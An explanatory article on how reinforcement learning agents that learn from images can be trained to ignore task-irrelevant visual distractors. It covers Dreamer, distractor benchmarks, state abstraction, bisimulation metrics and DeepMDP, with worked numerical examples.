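# Reinforcement learning representations that ignore task-irrelevant visual distractors

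## What are visual distractors, and why do agents encode them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many agents learn to steer a robot arm or drive a simulated car only from camera images. Most of what the camera records is irrelevant to the task, such as drifting clouds or traffic passing behind the robot. A visual distractor is a part of the image that varies but affects neither present nor future reward.

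Distractors cause trouble because the agent compresses each image into a short list of numbers before acting, and scenery can take up the limited room in that list. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to train the compression to leave out scenery, mostly by using reward to determine what matters. Some of the resulting agents score well in front of busy backgrounds, but a good score does not prove that the list leaves out the scenery.

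### A cheetah with a street behind it

The standard example of a visual distractor involves a simulated cheetah. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) includes the cheetah in a benchmark of simulated bodies that run on the physics engine MuJoCo. It is a flat, two-legged runner with six controls, and it earns reward for moving forward. If a video of street traffic plays behind it, the cars are distractors because they are irrelevant to that task.

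The usual formal frame for such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later reward count for less. The cheetah's state is 18 numbers that describe how its body is placed and how it is moving, and an action sets the six controls to values between −1 and 1. Reward depends only on the forward speed v, in metres per second:

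r(v) = max(0, min(v/10, 1))

Standing still earns 0, running at 5 m/s earns 0.5, and running at 10 m/s or faster earns 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, the total reward in an episode, lies between 0 and 1,000.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The value function gives the discounted reward the agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows that policy. Two cheetahs may run at the same speed and earn the same immediate reward, but if one is about to fall, its state has a lower value, so the agent needs to perceive more than speed. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister et al., 2020) defines relevance recursively: a part of the state matters if it influences the current reward, or if it influences later parts of the state that in turn influence later reward. The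 cheetah's speed affects reward immediately, and the angle of a hind leg affects it a moment later by changing the speed, but the cars in the video never affect reward.

An agent that learns from images has no access to the 18 numbers. Its encoder, a network, turns an image or a history of images into a short vector called the latent state, which the policy acts on. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 21,168 numbers per image, and a latent state of 50 numbers. A single frame does not show how fast anything is moving, so the encoder needs either several stacked frames or a memory of earlier ones.

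Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts how the latent state and reward will change under given actions, and can do so without generating images. For the cheetah, the model predicts the next strides and their rewards from the current latent state and a planned series of joint commands.

### How Dreamer trains its encoder

Dreamer, the agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, introduced, is the starting point for much of the work on distractors. It learns a world model from past experience and then trains its policy on trajectories that the world model imagines. The world model, encoder included, learns by maximising the expected sum, over time steps t, of three terms:

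ln q(oₜ | sₜ) + ln q(rₜ | sₜ) − β · KL( p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) )

Here oₜ is the image, sₜ the latent state, aₜ the action and rₜ the reward. A decoder network reconstructs the image from the latent state, and the first term is the log probability it assigns to the real image. The middle term is the log probability of the real reward, a single number, also predicted from the latent state.

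The last term, the dynamics regulariser, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It compares the encoder's estimate of the latent state, which uses the new image, with the latent dynamics model's forecast, made without that image. The weight β sets how heavily a mismatch is penalised. The term trains the dynamics model to forecast well and discourages the encoder from putting unpredictable information into the latent state.

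Dreamer keeps its world model fixed while it trains its policy and value function, so reward trains the encoder only through the prediction of rₜ. The encoder is therefore reward-trained in the sense that part of its training signal comes from reward, but it is also trained on the much larger task of reconstructing images.

*Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance in its extension of Dreamer. With such a decoder, the reconstruction loss reduces to a sum of squared errors over all pixels. Suppose the robot covers 5% of a 64 by 64 image, or about 205 of its 4,096 pixels. If the error per pixel is the same everywhere, 95% of the loss comes from the background. Halving the error on the background then cuts the loss by 47.5%, while halving the error on the robot cuts it by 2.5%. With three colour channels, the reconstruction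 loss sums 12,288 squared errors per image, and reward prediction contributes one.

The assumption of equal error fails when the background is plain. The decoder can store an unchanging background in its weights and soon redraws it almost perfectly, so the latent state need not carry anything about it, and the remaining loss concerns the robot. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) points out that every change in the image in the original Control Suite comes from a change in some task-relevant variable, so even a reconstruction loss leads the encoder to roughly the right features. When the background is a video, the decoder cannot redraw the current frame unless the latent state carries information about which frame is playing, so training pushes the encoder to supply it.

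Freed and colleagues add that Dreamer's probability model assumes the current latent state accounts for the current image with no further help from the past. The latent state therefore has to carry anything from earlier frames that helps predict the current one, such as a van that has been crossing the street for half a second. The dynamics term penalizes unpredicted content, but ordinary video is smooth and a van moving at a steady pace is easy to predict, so the penalty for keeping it is probably small.

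Dreamer's image reconstructions fit this account. When Fu and colleagues trained Dreamer on control tasks with driving videos in the background, the decoder reconstructed the street but missed the robot's outline. The return also fell, though less for larger models. In a simpler environment, where the agent had to move a blue block to a goal among other moving blocks, Dreamer confused the target with a yellow distractor.

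One possible way to avoid encoding distractors is to drop reconstruction and train the encoder only to predict reward. Hafner and colleagues grant that this should suffice in principle, given a large and diverse dataset, but they worry about finite data, especially when rewards are sparse and most steps give the encoder no training signal. Fu and colleagues object that predicting reward may take less information than choosing actions. For example, a humanoid robot's centre of mass is enough to predict its reward for moving forward, but choosing its next action may require its whole pose. In their view, reconstruction captures too much and reward prediction too little. Most later methods try to find something in between.

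### The test scenes

The original DeepMind Control Suite shows each robot from a constant camera view, under constant light, against a static background. It has no visual distractors, so it is of little use for studying them.

Zhang, Wu and Pineau introduced natural-video backgrounds in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They argued that popular test environments are very small. The source code of some Atari games takes up less than 100 kilobytes, and an agent that masters such a game may have learned very little about vision. They took clips of driving cars from Kinetics, a large collection of videos of human activities, and replaced the black parts of Atari screens with consecutive frames. They did the same with the floor behind four simulated MuJoCo bodies. Training and testing used the same 840 videos, so the benchmark did not test whether an agent could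 handle videos it had not seen in training.

Two years later, Zhang and a different set of colleagues brought the idea to the Control Suite with three versions of each task. One keeps the plain background. Another adds coloured circles that drift like the molecules of an ideal gas and pass through one another, so their motion is easy to predict. The hardest plays Kinetics videos in the background. Fu and colleagues used the same kind of background, with greyscale driving clips and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

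The Distracting Control Suite of Stone and colleagues goes beyond the background. It covers six tasks, the cheetah among them, and changes three things:

- The background shows videos from DAVIS, a dataset made for research on video segmentation. A clip plays forwards to its end and then backwards, so there are no cuts.
- The colours of all bodies in the scene shift.
- The camera moves around the robot, tilts, and comes closer or backs away.

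Each change can be static (drawn anew for each episode) or dynamic (continuing during the episode). The easy tier uses four videos, shifts each colour channel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, swings the camera by up to 9 degrees, and varies its distance between 0.95 and 1.15 times the original. The medium tier doubles all of these ranges. Stone and colleagues found that the three changes together hurt performance more than their separate effects would predict.

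Colour and camera changes are harder to ignore than a background such as a street, because they alter the robot's own pixels. An encoder could in principle mask out the street, but after a change of viewpoint it has to infer the same pose from a different image. To do that, it may have to estimate the camera angle at an intermediate step, even if the latent state doesn't include the angle.

Realistic ManiSkill, a 2023 benchmark, uses manipulation tasks instead of running. In the version that Freed and colleagues use, a robot arm lifts a cube or turns a faucet in front of real indoor scenes from the Matterport3D dataset. The simulator picks one of 88 scenes at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout, and training and evaluation use the same 88 scenes. On the Distracting Control Suite, by contrast, the same team evaluated the agent on four videos it had not seen in training, which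 helps distinguish an encoder that filters out backgrounds from one that has only got used to four of them.

### What it means to ignore the street

Claims that an agent "ignores" a distractor can mean three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

In the loosest sense, an agent ignores a distractor if it earns the same return with the distractor as without it. An agent can do this without using the image at all, as 2018 experiments by Zhang and colleagues show. Video distractors made only a small difference on their MuJoCo tasks, and they suspected that the agents were not using the image. When they replaced every image with random noise, two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, still learned policies as good as before. These policies were open-loop, meaning they chose movements without regard to what was in view. Since the agents had not learned to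 filter out the video, the team left these tasks out of its proposed benchmark.

The Control Suite is a little better protected against memorised routines because Tassa and colleagues vary the starting state. Stone and colleagues also include a "blind" agent, whose camera faces away from the robot, as a floor for comparison. In their medium tier with dynamic changes, the methods of the time barely beat it. But even an agent that clearly uses its camera images can encode the whole street in the background in its latent state without performing worse, if the policy network gives those entries no weight.

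A stricter meaning is invariance, where the latent state stays the same when only the distractor changes. If φ(x, b) is the latent state when the cheetah has pose and motion x and the background is b, invariance requires φ(x, b) = φ(x, b′) for any two backgrounds b and b′. Freed and colleagues tested for this by recording ten trajectories of a simulated reaching arm, rendering each over ten different videos, and comparing the latent states. They also checked whether a latent state's nearest neighbours shared its pose or its background. A trained network is unlikely to satisfy the equation exactly, so in practice the result is the ratio of how much the latent state changes with the background to how much it changes with the pose.

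The remaining meaning is that the distractor cannot be decoded from the latent state. This is tested with a probe, a small model trained on the output of the frozen encoder to recover, say, which video is playing. If the encoder were exactly invariant to the background, a probe could recover the background only through an accidental link between background and pose. If the encoder is nearly invariant, a probe may still succeed. Suppose the latent state is two numbers, x and 0.01·b, where x encodes the pose and b encodes the background on the same scale. Varying the background over its full range moves the latent state a hundredth as far as varying the pose does, and nearly all of the state's nearest neighbours will share its pose. Yet a probe can recover the background perfectly by multiplying the second number by 100. Noise can prevent this. The encoder of Freed and colleagues adds random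 noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a vector of length 1, which blurs very small differences. A latent state can also change with the background without revealing what the background is. If the state is the single number x + b, every change of background shifts it, but a probe cannot determine b without x.

A probe that succeeds proves that the information is in the representation, but a probe may fail only because it is too weak. Dreamer's decoder is in effect a probe trained alongside the encoder, so the same applies to the reconstructions that Fu and colleagues published. The recognisable street proves that the latent state held the street. The missing outline of the robot is weaker evidence that the pose was gone, because those few pixels add so little to the decoder's loss that it might have blurred them even if the latent state held the pose.

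## Which differences between states can be dropped without losing reward?

When an encoder maps two images to the same latent state, the policy must treat them the same way. This loses no reward if the images differ only in the traffic behind the cheetah, but it can lose a lot if the cheetah is steady in one and about to fall in the other. The theory of state abstraction covers which states an agent can merge without losing reward. Much of it predates the deep-learning work on distractors and concerns small decision processes with known probabilities, so its guarantees apply to image encoders only approximately.

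*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps every state s to an abstract state φ(s). In its example, an agent is in a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's position has two coordinates, x across the hallway and y along it, but only y affects how soon the agent gets out. Dropping x changes neither the best actions nor their values, and if the hallway is ten cells wide, it leaves a tenth of the states. The dissertation also notes that the abstract states must still allow a good policy, but that this alone does not ensure that a learning algorithm will find it.

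### The ladder of abstractions

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five types of state abstraction from the strictest to the most permissive. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the five types and their guarantees for planning, which computes a policy from a known model of rewards and transitions, and for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience.

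| States may merge if they agree on | What the agent may discard | Is planning on merged states optimal? | Is Q-learning on merged states optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and transitions between groups, under every action (bisimulation) | Features that never influence reward, now or later | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | How future reward is spread around its average | Yes | Yes |
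| The optimal value of every action | What happens to an agent that keeps making mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | How bad the other actions are | Yes | Yes, but the value estimates may never settle unless the agent explores with a fixed policy |
| The best action | How good the state is | Not always | Not always |

Each rung lets us merge any states that the rungs above it let us merge. This holds only if "every policy" means every policy that ignores the difference between the merged states. If a policy made the agent run only in front of a dark street, its reward would depend on the darkness.

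The stricter abstractions differ in subtle ways. Suppose one state leads to a certain reward of 0.5 and another to a coin toss between 0 and 1, after which the episode ends. Bisimulation separates the two states because their possible outcomes differ, but an abstraction that preserves only values can merge them because their average reward is the same. A coarser abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can merge a state where a wrong step would make a cheetah stumble with one where it would make the cheetah crash, provided that the best step and its value are the same in both.

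Walsh and colleagues illustrate three kinds of state abstraction with a small grid world. The state has four features: the coordinates x and y, a colour and a counter, and the last two can each take d values. One action raises the counter and reduces the reward by 1, whatever the counter's value. Another raises the colour and reduces the reward by 1 plus the current colour. An abstraction that preserves optimal action values must keep x, y and the colour, because the colour changes the reward for an action, even if that action is a bad one. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value needs just x and y, and one that preserves only the best action needs just x. With d = 100, the colour and counter multiply the number of states by 10,000. Dropping the counter reduces this factor to 100, and dropping both reduces it to 1. A distractor can be something the agent controls,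 as the counter is here.

Keeping only x gives the smallest representation, but planning with it produces a bad policy. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) shows why, using a criterion that is weaker than requiring equal optimal action values but stronger than requiring the same best actions. Two states may merge if each action has the same advantage over a reference action in both. Suppose that, ignoring discounting, two actions are worth 10 and 9 in state H, and 2 and 1 in state L. The advantage is 1 in both states, so they may merge. Merging preserves the best action but removes the difference in value between H and L, which the planner needs for earlier decisions. If it weighs the two states equally, it gives the merged state a value of 6. Given an earlier choice between moving to H and taking 7 at once, it will take the 7 and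 lose 3.

An agent that is still learning or planning therefore needs more information than a finished policy, which is one reason to aim for bisimulation. Another is that bisimulation is defined using only rewards and transitions, whereas checking whether two states have the same optimal values requires solving the task first.

### Bisimulation

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces bisimulation to 1960 work on Markov chains, which are random processes without actions or rewards. That work examined when a chain's states can be grouped so that the groups also form a Markov chain. The name "bisimulation" reflects the idea that two equivalent decision processes can simulate each other, meaning that an agent can do in either one whatever it can do in the other.

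A bisimulation is an equivalence relation ~, that is, a way of sorting states into groups. Whenever s ~ s′, two conditions must hold for every action a:

r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every group C

Here P(C | s, a) is the total probability that the next state belongs to group C. The two states must lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, but the individual next states can differ. For example, two cheetahs in the same pose with different videos behind them can reach the same next group, even though their next images are never the same.

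The definition of the groups refers to the groups themselves, so it may not be obvious how to find them. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) describes a procedure by Givan, Dean and Greig. It starts with all states in one group and separates those with different rewards. It then splits any group whose members move to the existing groups with different probabilities, and repeats this until no group splits. The result is the largest bisimulation, which is the one with the fewest groups.

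In a small example, a robot stands at the left or right of a room with a light or dark background, which makes four states. The background stays the same for the whole episode. The robot earns 1 for every step at the right and 0 for every step at the left. The action "stay" leaves it where it is, and "go right" moves it to the right or keeps it there. Grouping the states by reward gives a left group and a right group. From both left states, "stay" leads to the left group and "go right" leads to the right group. From both right states, either action leads to the right group. Neither group has to be split further, so the largest bisimulation has two groups, and they don't distinguish light backgrounds from dark ones.

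### From groups to distances

Exact bisimulation is sensitive to small differences in transition probabilities. If one state leads to a rewarding state with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, they fall into different groups, even if the reward is tiny. Ferns and colleagues point out that such probabilities usually come from experiments or estimates, so a small error can separate states that are equivalent in practice. They therefore replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and small for nearly bisimilar ones.

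The distance has to compare the probabilities of next states, for which Ferns and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich metric. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the least work needed to transform one distribution into the other. A distribution can be pictured as earth heaped on the states, with each heap's size equal to that state's probability. The work of moving earth is the amount moved times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance W is the least total work that turns one set of heaps into the other. Suppose that left and right are 1 apart. If one distribution puts all the earth at the left and the other puts half on each side, the plan with the least work moves half the earth over a distance of 1, so W = 0.5.

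The earth mover's distance depends on the distances between individual states. If (right, light) and (right, dark) are 0 apart, moving probability between them adds nothing to the total. Total variation, a simpler measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences in each state's probability. It would treat always arriving at (right, light) and always arriving at (right, dark) as completely different outcomes, though only the shade differs.

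The bisimulation metric combines the difference in immediate reward with the Wasserstein distance between next states:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ (1 − c) · |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c · W( P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a); d ) ]

The maximum is over all actions, so the metric uses the action for which the two states differ most. The constant c, at least 0 and below 1, sets the weight of later differences relative to immediate ones. Ferns and colleagues allow two separate weights but suggest c = γ as a natural choice.

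The distance d appears on both sides of the equation because it also determines how far earth has to move between states. It can be found by setting all distances to zero, computing the right-hand side, and repeating the calculation with the resulting distances. Ferns and colleagues prove that the distances rise towards the least fixed point, which is the smallest solution that another round would leave unchanged, and that the error after n rounds is at most cⁿ. At this fixed point, two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

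For the robot, let c = 0.9. Two states that differ only in shade earn the same reward, so their distance after the first round is 0. In every later round, each action takes both states to the same side of the room, again with different shades. The earth mover's distance between these next states is still 0, and multiplying it by 0.9 keeps the distance between the original states at 0.

A left state and a right state differ in reward by 1, so the first round gives them a distance of 0.1. In the second round, "go right" brings both robots to the right and adds nothing, but "stay" keeps them apart and adds 0.9 × 0.1. The maximum is then 0.19. The third round gives 0.271, and after n rounds the distance is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It passes 0.99 after 44 rounds. At the fixed point,

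d = 0.1 + 0.9·d, so d = 1.

The metric thus places the four states at two points, left and right, a distance of 1 apart.

### When the background opens a door

Now suppose a door between left and right is open when the background is light and closed when it is dark. In the dark, a robot on the left that chooses "go right" stays on the left. The rewards are the same as before, so the robot never earns anything for the shade itself.

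The first round again gives (left, light) and (left, dark) a distance of 0, because their rewards are equal. In the second round, "go right" takes one robot to the right and leaves the other at the left. These next states are already 0.1 apart, so the distance between the two left states becomes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. As the distance between a robot at the right and one stuck at the left grows to 1, the distance between the two left states grows to 0.9, so the shade is now task-relevant. Each round of the calculation takes in consequences one step further ahead, which is how relevance spreads backwards from reward.

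The shade still makes no difference at the right, because the robot has passed the door and both actions keep it there. The distance between (right, light) and (right, dark) therefore remains 0. The largest bisimulation now has three groups: left with an open door, left with a closed door, and right.

Many learning methods use a version of the metric that considers only one policy's actions instead of taking the maximum over all actions. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) restates Castro's 2020 theorem that this version exists and is unique for any fixed policy. It is easier to compute but can miss features that the policy does not yet use. If the robot always stays where it is, the door never affects its reward, and the two left states have distance 0. If it always goes right, their distance is 0.9. A representation that matched the staying policy's distances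 would omit the door before the robot had learned to use it.

### Sufficient and minimal representations

The room without a door has other bisimulations besides the largest one. Putting each of the four states in its own group gives a bisimulation, because the two conditions apply only to states that share a group, and every state agrees with itself. This partition keeps all the information about the shade. Merging the two right states while keeping the left states apart also gives a bisimulation. Merging only the left states does not, because "go right" would then lead them to different groups.

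All of these bisimulations are sufficient, meaning that they keep everything an agent needs to predict present and future reward. Only the largest is also minimal, because it keeps nothing else. (The lower rungs of the ladder show that choosing the best action may require even less information.) An encoder that copied the whole image into the latent state, including the street, would also be sufficient. Since a sufficient encoder can drop distractors but doesn't have to, something else in training has to push it towards the coarsest grouping.

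Freed and colleagues explicitly acknowledge this gap. Their encoder groups histories instead of single images. They prove that the grouping is a bisimulation when the training objective is perfectly optimized, assuming that the networks can make exact predictions and the training data cover all histories and actions. But an encoder that preserves the entire history can reach the same optimum, so the theorem does not imply that the encoder discards the street. The pressure to discard it has to come from the noise they add to the latent state, which limits how much information the state can hold. The noise also makes exact sufficiency impossible, so for the agent they train, they prove only that the objective measures how far the encoder falls short of exact sufficiency.

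Training an encoder to match the bisimulation metric pushes it more directly to ignore distractors. The metric assigns distance 0 to states that differ only in a distractor, so an encoder whose latent distances matched it exactly would give those states the same representation. Zhang and colleagues train their encoder towards this match in deep bisimulation for control. In practice the match is only approximate, so a probe may still recover the background from the representation.

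### What the metric guarantees about value

Ferns and colleagues also prove that states close together in the metric have similar optimal values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and c is at least as large as the discount factor γ, then

|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) / (1 − c)

where V* is the value function of the best policy. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz: its values can differ by at most a constant times the distance. The proof follows the structure of value itself. An optimal value consists of an immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The first part of the metric covers the difference in immediate reward. The Wasserstein part covers the difference in expected next value, because the average of a Lipschitz function cannot change by more than the cost of moving the earth, times the same constant. Ferns and colleagues apply this argument round by round,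 starting from zero values and zero distances.

With γ = c = 0.9, a robot that stays at the right forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A robot at the left with an open door has a value of 9, because it reaches the right one step later, and a robot behind a closed door has a value of 0. The distance between the open-door and closed-door states is 0.9, so the theorem allows their values to differ by up to 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which is the actual difference. In the room without a door, the left and right states have values of 9 and 10, so they differ by only 1. The theorem allows a difference of 10, because the metric includes the case in which both robots stay put forever, even though no good policy would stay at the left.

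States that are close in the metric must have similar values, but states with equal values can still be far apart, so the metric may preserve differences that are irrelevant to the best policy.

The guarantee weakens quickly when merging is approximate. If every state in a cluster lies within ε of a chosen centre, Ferns and colleagues show that the cluster's optimal value differs from that of any member by at most 2ε / ((1 − c)(1 − γ)). With c = γ = 0.9, this is 200ε. Values lie between 0 and 10, so the bound rules nothing out once ε reaches 0.05, and it gets looser as γ approaches 1. This bound covers the worst case, and on a grid of 25 cells, Ferns and colleagues found actual errors below their bounds. A tighter bound that uses average distances within each cluster followed the shape of the error well.

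They computed the metric for every pair of cells, but did not consider this practical even for larger finite problems. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extended the theory to continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot. The metric is therefore well defined for control tasks, but an agent that learns from images still has to estimate it from samples.

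### Bisimulation and the causes of reward

Zhang and colleagues also connect bisimulation to causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A variable is a causal ancestor of reward if a chain of arrows leads from it to reward. The cheetah's speed and leg angles are ancestors, while the cars in the video are not. In the room, the shade is an ancestor when it controls the door, because it then affects the robot's next position.

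Their theorem, taken from an earlier paper, states that the groups of a bisimulation partition correspond to the smallest set of features that predicts current and future reward. They conclude that this set consists of the causal ancestors of reward. An encoder based on it should therefore be unaffected by an intervention such as a change from day to night, as long as the change affects neither the dynamics nor the reward. They state this robustness for linear function approximation, which is much simpler than a deep network. Their formal framework also treats a stack of images as the complete state, although a few frames may not show everything that matters.

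The theorem must refer to the largest bisimulation, since a partition that keeps every state apart also preserves non-ancestors. Even then, the latent state may not contain every ancestor at every moment. In the room with a door, the shade is an ancestor of reward, but the largest bisimulation drops it once the robot is at the right. This happens because bisimulation compares individual states, whereas an ordinary causal graph has an arrow if a variable matters in any state. Losing the shade could matter if the encoder were reused with a new reward, such as one for going back through the door.

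Finite data are also a problem, because bisimulation compares what would happen under every action in every state. If the robot has never tried to go right in the dark, its data cannot show whether the shade controls a door or is only background.

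## What does an encoder keep if it predicts reward and its own next state?

Gelada and colleagues train a network to meet the two conditions in the definition of bisimulation, without computing the bisimulation metric. Their world model, DeepMDP, predicts the immediate reward and the next latent state from the current latent state and an action. It never generates an image, so nothing in its training requires the latent state to describe the scenery.

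### The two losses

For a state s and an action a, DeepMDP's training penalises a reward loss and a latent transition loss:

L_R(s, a) = |r(s, a) − r̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P(s, a) = W( φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a) )

Here φ is the encoder, r̄ is the reward model, P̄ is the latent dynamics model, and φP(· | s, a) is the distribution of latent states that the encoder produces from the real next images. W is again the earth mover's distance, now measured in the space of latent states. The reward loss is the error in the predicted reward, and the transition loss is the distance between the predicted next latent states and the encoded ones.

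In their experiments, Gelada and colleagues assume that each action has a single outcome. W then reduces to the distance between one predicted vector and one encoded vector, which is much easier to compute. The assumption also changes how the encoder treats distractors.

### What small losses guarantee

Suppose L_R and L_P are the largest values that the two losses take over all states and actions. Take any policy that acts on the latent state, and suppose its value in the latent model changes by at most K for each unit of latent distance. Gelada and colleagues prove that

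|Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ (L_R + γ·K·L_P) / (1 − γ)

where Q is the value of an action in the real environment and Q̄ its value in the latent model.

The proof follows one step of prediction. Let E be the largest error in value. The value of an action is its reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The reward is off by at most L_R. The predicted next latent state is off by at most L_P, which changes its value by at most K·L_P. The value assigned to the next state may also be off by up to E. So E ≤ L_R + γ(K·L_P + E), and solving for E gives the bound.

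With both losses at 0.01, K = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is (0.01 + 0.0099) / 0.01 = 1.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100, so the latent model's value for any action is off by at most 2% of that range. An agent that follows the latent model's best policy loses at most twice the bound, or 3.98.

These figures depend heavily on K. For the latent model's best policy, Gelada and colleagues can guarantee only that K is at most K_R / (1 − γ·K_P), where K_R and K_P measure how steeply the predicted reward and the predicted next state change with the latent state. If both are 1, this limit is 100, and the bound on the value error rises to 100, the whole range of values. The guarantee also requires K_P to be below 1/γ, or about 1.01 here, so that two nearby latent states move apart by at most about 1% per step. Gelada and colleagues call this assumption relatively strong,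 and it probably fails for a robot about to trip.

K also matters because an encoder can reduce the transition loss by making its vectors smaller. Halving every latent vector halves L_P but doubles K, so the bound doesn't change. The training losses don't correct for this shrinking, so Gelada and colleagues add a penalty on steep functions.

A related theorem limits which states the encoder can merge. In the example above, if two states share a latent state, their action values differ by at most 3.98, and if both losses are zero, the values are equal. The bisimulation distance between two states is also at most a constant times their latent distance, plus a term that vanishes with the losses, so when the losses are small, states that are close in the latent space must behave alike. The encoder can still place states that behave alike any distance apart. For example, a cheetah in front of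 a van and the same cheetah in front of an empty street may have completely different latent states. In the terms of state abstraction, small losses make the latent state nearly sufficient, but not necessarily minimal.

Training minimises the average loss on the data because no agent can measure its largest loss over all possible images. The value bound still holds on average for the states that a policy visits, provided the losses are averaged over those same visits. Values may be badly wrong in states the policy rarely visits. The theorem that links latent distance to bisimulation covers only the worst-case losses.

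### A circular track

Gelada and colleagues first tried the method in DonutWorld, a small environment where an agent runs around a ring-shaped track. The reward for each step is the angle the agent covers clockwise, and the agent moves fastest in the middle of the track. The encoder receives greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels and has to compress them to a latent state of two numbers, which is enough to describe the agent's position. The training data covered all positions and actions evenly, so exploration played no part.

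To inspect the result, they picked positions on the track and mapped how far each one's latent state lay from those of all other positions. DeepMDP's latent distances matched the real ones well. Those of an autoencoder, a network trained only to reconstruct its input, made less sense, even when its reconstructions were almost perfect.

A second version has four identical tracks side by side. The agent starts on a random track and can never leave it. The track number is a distractor, since it changes the image but never the reward, and DeepMDP's latent state hardly varied with it. This is the clearest case in the DeepMDP experiments of an encoder dropping a distractor, but the two losses may not be the only reason. The track number never changes during an episode, so a latent state that included it would be just as easy to predict. But the latent state had only two numbers, and describing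 the position takes both. Including the track number would have meant fitting four small copies of the ring into the same space, and the reward and dynamics models would have had to learn each copy separately. A wider latent state would have had room for the track number.

### Atari, and the case that needed reconstruction

For the Atari games, Gelada and colleagues added the two losses to C51, an agent that learns a probability distribution over returns instead of only their average. C51 and the added losses trained the same encoder, so its reward signal came from value learning as well as reward prediction. The researchers ran 60 games with three random seeds each and compared the best average score that each agent reached during training. The DeepMDP losses raised this score in 44 games, left it unchanged in 2 and lowered it in 14. It rose from 38,929 to 78,848 in *StarGunner* and fell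 from 73,943 to 37,854 in *ElevatorAction*.

They also replaced the transition loss with other tasks: reconstructing the current image, predicting the next image, and predicting C51's next output. Predicting the next latent state worked best. Gelada and colleagues conclude that modelling whole frames forces irrelevant information into the latent state. The scores fit that explanation, but they are indirect evidence. In *Asteroids*, for example, the rocks' colours vary at random without affecting play, and the score rose from 1,125 to 1,982, but nobody tested whether the encoder had stopped recording the colours. The latent state could easily have stored them, since it held 11 × 11 × 64 = 7,744 numbers, more than a quarter as many as the input.

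The transition loss seems to account for most of the benefit. In a comparison of weightings, using the transition loss without the reward loss matched the full method, while using the reward loss without the transition loss made performance collapse on *Seaquest*. However, C51's value learning ran in every case, so the encoder always had a reward signal.

When Gelada and colleagues trained the encoder on the DeepMDP losses alone and let C51 learn from its frozen output, the latent states collapsed to zero for every image. A constant latent state is perfectly predictable, so the transition loss pushes the encoder towards one, and only the reward loss pushes against it. Larger batches, which contain more varied rewards, did not solve the problem. After they added a reconstruction loss, the agent matched a modest baseline, C51 on top of an encoder with fixed random weights. The improvements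 across the 60 games did not involve reconstruction.

In DonutWorld, the representation collapsed in the same way early in training but recovered within a few thousand steps. It could not have recovered if the reward had been constant, because a constant latent state would have reduced both losses to zero. An agent with sparse rewards is in nearly the same situation for much of its training.

### Predictable and unpredictable backgrounds

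Suppose the background turns light or dark at random at every step, and one entry of the latent state records the shade as 0 or c. A dynamics model that predicts a single next value for this entry will be off by at least c/2 on average. Setting c to zero removes this error without affecting the reward loss, so training pushes the encoder to discard the shade.

If the shade instead stays the same for a whole episode, the dynamics model only has to copy it, and the error is zero for any c. The same is true of a van that crosses the street at constant speed, if the latent state includes its position and speed. Neither loss trains the encoder to drop such features. They may well stay, because an encoder starts with random weights that pass on some of everything in the image.

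The encoder is pushed to discard random scenery because the dynamics model is assumed to predict a single outcome. A model that could output probabilities would assign one half each to light and dark, which matches the encoded distribution exactly, so the transition loss would be zero. Under the losses as Gelada and colleagues define them, the encoder can therefore keep even random scenery without increasing the loss.

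Experiments with other latent-prediction methods are consistent with this account. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) adds between 16 and 256 random numbers, redrawn at every step, to the inputs of simulated robots. As more numbers were added, agents that predicted their own next latent state lost performance much more slowly than agents that predicted their next observation. With 128 random numbers, however, every method did badly on the four-legged Ant.

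*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) compares the two kinds of distractor. Its images show a dot moving over background noise that is either new in every frame or fixed for all 17 frames of a sequence. The encoders learned from a million sequences without reward, and their training included terms that require latent states to differ from one another, to prevent collapse. A linear probe could locate the dot when the noise changed in every frame. With fixed noise, the latent-prediction methods failed this test, while reconstruction still worked unless the noise was very bright.

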